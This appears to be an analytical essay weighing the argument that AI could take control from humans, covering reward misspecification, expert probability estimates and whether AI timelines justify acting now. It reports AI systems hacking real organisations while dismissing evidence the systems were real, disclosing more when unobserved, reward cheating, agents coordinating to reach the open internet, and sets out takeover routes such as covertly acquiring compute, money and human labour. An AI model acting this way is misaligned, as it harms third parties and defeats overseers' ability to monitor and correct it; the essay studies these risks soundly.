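Developers can't specify everything they want, so they often reward something that is easier to measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such mistakes may be hard to find in a more advanced AI, because researchers can't yet reliably read its aims, and an AI with unwanted aims might have a reason to hide them.

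Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will happen, but he doubts they will be bad enough to lead an AI to take over. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To take over, an AI would have to care so little about people that it was willing to permanently disempower them to achieve its goal. Thorstad says that more money would help him with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

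He also argues that the best-known failures come from very simple systems. The agent with the bucket had no information about what tomatoes were for, whereas a language model contains a lot of information about what people want. Thorstad tested this with an example of Russell's, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. Its reply was that it would not, because the point was to save lives.

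A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task. Anthropic mentions in a September 2026 assessment that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had previously called price-fixing unethical.

The evidence supports only the claim that a more capable AI might seek control, so the premise that it would is too strong. Thorstad is right that a small error in an AI's aims doesn't make a takeover likely, but nobody has shown that errors will stay small when AI works for months at a time with far more power than it has today.

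### What the security incidents revealed

Anthropic's assessment mainly concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

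The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took such statements as a sign of what its models believed, but later decided this was a mistake. When its researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

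Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between AIs and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic was judging its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The incidents fit Omohundro's warning better than they fit the idea of an AI that loves power, because the models did harm as a means to ordinary tasks that people had given them. The incidents also count somewhat against Thorstad's optimism, since these were advanced language models and their understanding of human wishes didn't stop them.

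Other results suggest that training can reduce the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on extra exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for giving up. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in new situations, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy and partly because its staff found the alternative more useful. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

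It is unclear how far such improvements extend beyond the situations used in training. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that some alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended values and behaviour, carries over to very different situations. In December its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that such training often carries over poorly. Both can be true if some kinds of training carry over better than others, but developers need to know in advance which kinds will work in untested situations.

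Bad habits learned in training can also carry over to other situations. Anthropic deliberately trained one model to earn rewards by cheating on its tasks, then put it in a simulation where it could complete an exercise only by attacking another organisation. Notes from other AI agents described how to carry out the attack. The model attacked in 38 percent of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. Training on badly designed tasks that reward cheating could therefore make a model more willing to join in harm that other AIs have started.

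This is still a long way from a lasting, coordinated attempt at control. Such an attempt would need many copies of an AI to share an aim that outlasted any single task, and to hide it from the people who test and monitor them. In the real incidents, each run involved one copy working for 10 to 34 hours, leaving little opportunity for coordination. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious, but it was looking for signs of internet access and could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

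The lack of concealment is somewhat reassuring, since a model working towards control would have had good reason to hide its actions. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so what it disclosed depended partly on its audience. Also, none of these models had a realistic chance of gaining lasting control. By Tarsney's reasoning, an AI's aims are least likely to lead it to seek power in that situation, so good behaviour now is only limited evidence about a future AI that could succeed.

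## How humans could lose control, and how likely experts think it is

The last premise of the argument is that an AI seeking control of Earth would prevail over the people who own the data centres, run the power stations and command armies. It might do so in a sudden takeover, over weeks or months, despite human resistance. Humans could also lose control gradually, even if no AI sought control and every AI did what its owners asked.

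### What AI would need for a sudden takeover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that the book neglects technical limits and that nobody has observed an AI improving itself autonomously. That objection has weakened since AI began speeding up AI research.

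Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the AI would win. Yudkowsky often compares this to chess, where a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison assumes both players start with the same pieces. A beginner with a full set can beat a grandmaster who has only a king and two pawns, and an AI would start with very little, since it would own nothing and run on computers whose owners could switch it off.

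Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, lists what such an AI could try to acquire. More computing power would let it run more copies, or run them faster, but chips are expensive and in demand. It could get money by selling useful services or by stealing. It could try to break into other computers, though other AI might have strengthened their defences by then. It would have to hide all this from companies, banks and governments, which would be hard to do with a large factory or laboratory.

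An AI's biggest advantage might be coordination, since its copies could share information much better than people do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that hundreds of AI agents coordinated to reach the open internet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the number at 700 and says they were trying to solve a problem. The agents worked together and escaped notice for a while, as an AI attempting a takeover would have to do. But solving a test problem is a much smaller aim than lasting control, and people eventually discovered what the agents had done.

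The largest obstacle to an AI taking control is physical work. Optimists cited by the Los Angeles Times argue that even the strongest AI would need people to build and operate things, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. But an AI could get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and some might help willingly. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials could govern nearly 300 million people in India because Indians did most of the work of government and much of the soldiering. An AI that needed human labour could therefore still rule, but people would have a chance to refuse. That protection will shrink as companies automate more factories, laboratories and weapons.

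The same dependence makes early extinction less likely, because an AI would need people to run the power grid until robots could replace them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. Vermeer (2025) also argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be hard, even for an AI.

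### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can afford it because the customer's own work is useful to someone else. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But strikes work only if employers need the strikers, and people need an income to influence the economy through what they buy.

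Suppose AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose customers to faster rivals, so companies let AI decide. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike. The government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, so it has less reason to care what citizens want. These companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and win rules that let them replace more people. Students stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which leaves fewer people able to do the work without it.

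Because no AI plots against humans in this scenario, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

People could become richer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays workers 60, and AI then makes it ten times as large. If workers' share falls to 10 percent, they earn 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would be absolute if workers' share fell to 3 percent. They would then earn 30 units, half of what they had, and AI companies might also have bid up the price of land and energy, so some people could struggle to afford food and heating.

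The rest of the money would still belong to someone. If a few thousand shareholders owned all the AI, human dominance would end only if they too stopped making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and owners who kept overruling good AI advice would fall behind those who followed it. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The executive can still click "no", but at some point doing so might bankrupt the company. A general who did the same might lose the war.

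*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. That assumption is questionable, because people who were losing their jobs and influence would probably object while they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence those votes, and that a problem in the economy would spread to politics and culture. Their argument shows how humans could lose control, but gives little idea of how quickly this would happen or how much resistance would stop it.

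### Reasons to expect humans to stay in control

The best-known case that humans will stay in charge is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do. This lag would give organisations time to add safeguards such as audits and automatic shut-offs, and supervising AI would become a larger part of people's jobs. They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and argue that a very capable AI has little power if it can't spend money or operate machinery without permission.

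AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption and their idea that people can control AI without aligning it. AI companies' own behaviour supports the criticism about adoption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that these companies are close to completely handing over the practical work of AI research to AI, and that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. But AI companies adopt AI unusually quickly, because their staff understand it and nearly all their work is digital. A hospital or a nuclear power station will probably move much more slowly. The evidence therefore weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a sudden takeover, which could start inside an AI company, more than their case against gradual loss of control across a whole society.

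Slow adoption would also delay gradual disempowerment without preventing it. If people hand over their decisions over forty years instead of ten, they have more time to change course, but they still have to want to. Narayanan himself seems to expect chief executives to leave many important decisions to AI. People who lost physical work to machines could move to mental work, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what role human brains would have once AI makes those decisions.

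Narayanan and Kapoor describe their account as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still think there is a 10 percent chance of a much worse one.

Rival AI systems could stop one another from taking over, but humans could still lose all their power. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. Humans could end up in the same position among competing AIs.

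Human institutions might also correct problems as they appear. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. Governments have begun to act on AI too. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough to avoid catastrophe, but he doesn't count on them. Global warming is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about warming in the 1980s. Developers might also hide a problem instead of solving it. If they punish an AI for lies they detect, it may learn to tell lies they can't detect, and they would then stop seeing warnings while the danger remained.

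Trade might make peace more attractive than conflict. Suppose an AI could get 50 percent of the world's resources by trading with people, while a war would destroy a tenth of everything. The AI would get the remaining 90 percent if it won and nothing if it lost, so fighting would be better for it than trading, on average, only if its chance of winning were above 56 percent. If that chance rose to 80 percent, it could expect 72 percent from a war, and people would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace. Because war destroys resources, some deal is always better than war for both sides, but the human share shrinks as the AI gets stronger.

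The law could help people keep their share. AIs that relied on courts to protect their property from one another might hesitate to seize human property, in case their own was next. But powerful groups have often denied others the law's protection. European settlers in America, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans. An agreement between humans and AI would be safest if people made it while they could still enforce it, and if the AI still had much to lose by breaking it later.

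### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated how likely the whole argument was to be true by assigning probabilities to six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or scientific research.

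| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
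| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5 percent that people usually quote is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Humans could lose control without the future being bad, so the chance that AI ends human dominance in this way is the 5.4 percent one row up.

The first of the six probabilities is that the AI will arrive by 2070. If Carlsmith had been certain of that, his overall estimate would have been about 8 percent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, so expecting the AI sooner can hardly explain the whole increase. He must also have become more worried about some of the other steps, or about scenarios that don't fit the six steps.

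He warned against relying much on the result. When he used his lowest and highest plausible values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely want to give any claim more than about 90 percent, so splitting the same argument into more steps lowers the total. Ten steps at 90 percent each give only 35 percent. People also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, safeguards would have failed badly, so the next safeguard would be more likely to fail than it seems today. The calculation also leaves out other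 routes to the same outcome, including gradual disempowerment.

Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason. In response to the other criticisms, he argues that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He repeated the calculation with three broader claims and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to his original numbers. His estimate may also be biased upward, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and he was already worried when he chose to study it.

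### The probabilities experts give

Surveys and public warnings have produced very different numbers, partly because they concern different events.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
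| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | About 2029 | 70% |

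The AI Impacts median doubled from 5 percent in 2023, but this probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 percent. According to Portfolio, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

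The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about deaths, so its figures don't measure the chance that humans lose control. They exclude a takeover that killed few people and a gradual loss of power. The experts thought a catastrophe was more likely if AI progressed faster. Their median estimate of the chance of one by 2030 was 0.08 percent if progress was slow and 1 percent if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely, giving a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

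Some alarming figures are based on a similarly low threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with losses of $100 billion enough to qualify.

Experts disagree widely even when they forecast the same event. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. The highest median estimate from any group was a 4.75 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the individual answers, except those of exactly zero, into yearly risks. The middle 90 percent of these are equivalent to a risk of between about one in a million and 37 percent by 2100.

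The warnings of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times shortened this to "this decade", which would end the period about six years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called 10 percent a reasonable estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and that Williams reportedly put it at 70 percent. Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near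 term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak, and others with lower estimates had less reason to. Such selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked, and the average answer was about 50 percent.

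In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes the more basic criticism that nobody has any data on AI causing human extinction. By contrast, the chance of rain comes from physics and long records, and the chance of dying in a plane crash comes from a century of flights. She calls a probability of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging many hunches doesn't help. She also suspects that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their guesses about extinction better than anyone else's.

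Shendruk is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, and a difference between 5 and 10 percent means very little. But the lack of data doesn't justify assuming that the risk is either zero or high. Governments and companies have to decide what to do before any data exist, and in doing so they will treat the risk as either large or small. Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because they make disagreements clearer than phrases such as "significant risk" do.

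The reasons behind Hubinger's 10 percent estimate are easier to check than the estimate itself. Along with the number, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Outsiders could test that claim by asking the company for its plan and looking for gaps.

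## Whether arrival in 2035 or 2080 changes the case for acting now

Nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, so developers need time to find out, and governments need time to write and enforce rules. How much time they have depends on when general AI arrives. Someone who expects it around 2035 seems to have a much stronger reason to act now than someone who expects it around 2080. Some people disagree because they think preparation will take so long that work should start now either way. Others think a date as late as 2080 would make most of today's work a waste.

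### Russell's asteroid and his aliens

Russell argued in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that when to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency programme at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how long the work would take.

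The message from aliens that Ngo borrowed from Russell illustrates the same point. In Time's retelling of Russell's version from *Human Compatible*, the aliens email to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity automatically replies that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

In the same book, he estimated that superintelligence was about eighty years away, arriving in roughly 2100, so he wasn't assuming that AI was close. He wanted to start early because the job was so big. AI researchers would have to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, which was then the standard approach.

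Unlike an asteroid on a known course, dangerous AI isn't certain to arrive. The astronomer Martin Rees has used the example of an asteroid that might miss, apparently when writing about climate change. As an interviewer for the Future of Life Institute recalls it, people would act on a 10 percent chance of a strike in 2100 rather than wait for better technology.

For some people, the only question about timing is whether superintelligence will arrive within their own lifetimes or those of people they care about. For them, if it probably will and nobody knows how to make it safe, there is as much reason to act when it is 20 years away as when it is 5. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wants people to spend much less time on dates. Elmore (2025) writes in *Enough about AI timelines* that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close. On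 this view, a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably weak. Elmore campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, until it is safe to continue.

The value of a pause depends more on when general AI would arrive than Elmore allows. If it would otherwise arrive in 2035, a pause that starts now holds back the dangerous models. If it would arrive in 2080, the same pause also holds back decades of fairly safe models, some of which might have helped cure diseases. Voters may well stop supporting the pause before it is needed.

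Other preparations cost much less. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway. If it arrives in the early 2030s and they haven't prepared, companies may release dangerous AI without safeguards. This is a good argument for cheap measures, but a much weaker one for Russell's proposal to rebuild the whole field of AI.

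### Overpopulation on Mars

The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the best-known case against worrying early. In 2015, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he saw no realistic path from the AI he was building to the kind that frightened Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Two years later he still compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Stanford GSB, 2017). He thought AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, and that the hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of job losses.

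Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years is for sentient AI, not general AI, and AI doesn't have to be sentient to take control. Job losses are also more closely tied to this problem than he suggests, because people who lose their jobs to AI lose some of their influence. Russell replies to Ng's Mars comparison that nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. That is a little unfair to AI developers, who, unlike settlers without air, can fix some problems along the way.

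Yann LeCun took a position between the two in 2015. According to a comment in the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought people should talk about the dangers of human-level AI but not yet act on them, because it wasn't near.

The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument for waiting than Ng's. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book, he objects that the asteroid comparison is far too specific, because people don't know what future AI systems will look like or how they will fit into society. He compares the warning to being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with humanity one day, and that people will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. Preparing so early is like preparing for nuclear weapons in 1500. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing, and until AI has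 one, Hanson would save resources and keep learning.

His argument is strong if general AI arrives in 2080. That is 54 years away, as far from today as 1972, when Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues. A safety researcher then would have studied programs that followed handwritten rules, and little of that research would help anyone control a language model.

But if general AI arrives in 2035, Hanson's final decade began in 2025. Researchers now have concrete systems to study, including some that have broken into other organisations' computers. His advice to wait until the last decade therefore means starting now if general AI arrives in 2035, or around 2070 if it arrives in 2080, and nobody knows which date is right.

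### What a late forecast implies about the next 15 years

Even a forecast with a median of 2080 leaves some chance that general AI will arrive much earlier, and the case for acting now depends on that chance.

Take two forecasters in 2026, one with a median of 2035 and the other with a median of 2080. Both have lognormal timelines, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, each forecaster gives about a two in three chance that the wait will be between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median wait. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

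P(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*))

where *m* is the median wait, 9 or 54 years, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Arrival by | Median of 2035 | Median of 2080 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 28% | 0.9% | 32 |
| 2036 | 54% | 5% | 12 |
| 2041 | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| 2056 | 89% | 28% | 3 |
| 2080 | 96% | 50% | 2 |

General AI is seven times as likely to arrive in the next 15 years on the earlier forecast as on the later one, and 32 times as likely to arrive in the next five. The choice of forecast therefore matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do before the next election. It matters much less to a 30-year-old who wants to know whether general AI will arrive by 2080, when they would be 84. Some people who disagree about whether the date matters may have different periods in mind.

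The 10 percent in the table depends on the spread of the timeline as much as on its median. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the first forecaster would give an 85 percent chance of arrival by 2041, and the second only 0.5 percent. Someone that sure of a late date could reasonably put off most of the work, but that confidence seems hard to justify after forecasters missed the progress in mathematics by decades.

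With the wider spread, it would also be a mistake to wait until arrival looks likely within the next ten years. The second forecaster starts with a 5 percent chance of arrival in the coming decade. If the forecaster learned nothing except that general AI hadn't arrived yet, this chance would never rise above about 14 percent, so anyone waiting for it to become high could still be waiting when general AI arrived.

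### Whether a 10 percent chance is worth paying for

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that possible. The later forecast gives general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, which is a good deal lower than the volcano's risk, and general AI might arrive without doing any harm. If it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, the chance that AI kills everyone by about 2041 is 7 percent on the earlier forecast and 1 percent on the later one.

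The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the example of a 1 percent risk of death. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

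In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile, even when he placed no value on future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that some scenarios called for over 20 percent of GDP. These figures assume that money can reduce the risk, but extra funding may achieve very little if researchers have no promising ideas to spend it on.

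Reducing a risk can also be worthwhile without being the best use of the next dollar. A grant-maker might think that, if general AI is due around 2035, a million dollars spent on AI safety does three times as much good as the same sum spent on preventing pandemics. If the later forecast makes the AI grant a seventh as valuable, it does less than half as much good as the pandemic grant. AI safety is also less neglected than it was in Ng's day, because companies and governments now pay for some of it. People who say that other problems are more pressing could therefore be right on the later forecast and wrong on the earlier one, even though AI safety is worth some spending on either forecast.

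### How long preparation takes

Russell's asteroid analogy is persuasive because nobody knows how long deflecting an asteroid would take. The table uses the two forecasts to show how much this kind of uncertainty matters for AI. It gives the chance that general AI arrives before people have finished preparing, if they start now and if they wait ten years.

| Preparation takes | Median of 2035, start in 2026 | Median of 2035, start in 2036 | Median of 2080, start in 2026 | Median of 2080, start in 2036 |
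|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28% | 70% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 20 years | 79% | 89% | 16% | 28% |
| 40 years | 93% | 96% | 38% | 47% |

If preparation takes five years, the arrival date matters a great deal, because a ten-year delay raises the chance of being unprepared by 42 percentage points on the 2035 forecast but by only 9 on the 2080 forecast. If preparation takes 20 years, the same delay adds 10 points on the 2035 forecast and 12 on the 2080 forecast. Someone who expects general AI in 2080 then has slightly more to gain from starting now, because on the 2035 forecast preparation would probably finish too late even if it started today.

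Unfinished preparations usually help, but the calculation assumes that preparation is useless until it is finished. It therefore understates the case for starting now if general AI arrives in 2035.

Some preparation takes decades. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, Ord says governments should guard against early AI while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years. Nobody knows how long the technical work of making a superintelligence safe will take, because nobody has done it before.

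### Whether early work keeps its value

Later researchers will know more than today's and will have better AI to help them. But in 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the dilemma that people can easily change a technology while it is new, before they know what harm it will do, and find it hard to change by the time they know.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a single AI developer with a 12-month lead should use that lead to pause. During the pause, the developer can move its research chips to safety work, so that safety knowledge grows about 2.2 times as fast as usual. What it learns from an early pause protects it for longer, but some of that knowledge will be out of date by the time it builds later AI systems. In this model, waiting is better only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and the early knowledge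 would also have become outdated. Even then, the dangers the developer faces while it waits may outweigh the gain.

Both conditions are easier to meet over half a century than over a few years of development at one company. A developer who expects dangerous models within a few years can't assume that waiting is better, but if such models arrive in 2080, much of today's technical research would probably be obsolete by then.

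Preparation other than technical research may stay useful for longer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't leave every problem to future advanced AI, because some problems will arise before it exists, some opportunities will disappear early, and some measures take a long time to work. An agreement to share power over AI, for example, would be easier to reach before any country was sure of winning the race. That is a reason to negotiate early even if general AI arrives late, though an agreement signed in 2030 would have to survive many changes of government before 2080.

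### Whether there will be a clear warning

People can't count on Hanson's decade of better knowledge, which would make waiting fairly safe. General AI may need conceptual breakthroughs, and those don't come with ten years' notice. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the field needed them, and in 1977 he guessed that general AI would take "five to 500 years". Russell considered this still true in 2022.

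Forecasters have sometimes failed to see large advances coming. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold that July. Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI to last until it is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. But AI has improved in public for years, and anyone who has used it since 2022 has had some warning. A complete surprise is therefore unlikely, though people could still be wrong by several years about when transformative AI will arrive.

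People also have to act on a warning. In an interview by Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell describes a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive believed that only governments could stop the race between companies, and that they wouldn't do so without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell's examples include a small engineered pandemic and a global recession caused by an attack on financial markets, each of which he thinks could kill thousands or millions of people. If the executive is right, governments will act only on a warning that is itself a catastrophe.

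There is some evidence that milder warnings work. After more than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, Russell told Time that "humanity returned to the office".

A late date helps only if people use the extra years. Russell gives a 75 percent chance that the boom in AI investment will collapse, and hopes that the world would spend any "decade of respite" redirecting AI towards safer designs. But the world might just as easily lose interest. If investors and voters decided that AI had been overhyped, funding for safety research could disappear along with other AI funding, and people might reach 2080 no better prepared than they would have been in 2035.

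### How much a later harm counts

Economists usually give future harms less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of *r* a year, a harm that comes *n* years later counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*n* as much.

| Discount rate | Weight of a harm in 2080, compared with the same harm in 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 11% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm that comes 45 years later counts for about a quarter as much. The two forecasts differ by less than this, because the later one includes some chance of early arrival and the earlier one some chance of late arrival. Averaged over all possible dates, a harm that comes with general AI counts for 71 percent as much as the same harm today under the earlier forecast, and 27 percent under the later one. The earlier forecast therefore makes the harm 2.7 times as important, rather than 3.8 times, as a fixed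 45-year gap would imply. Multiplying this figure by the sevenfold difference in the chance of arrival by 2041 would count the same difference twice, because both measure how much sooner AI is likely to come.

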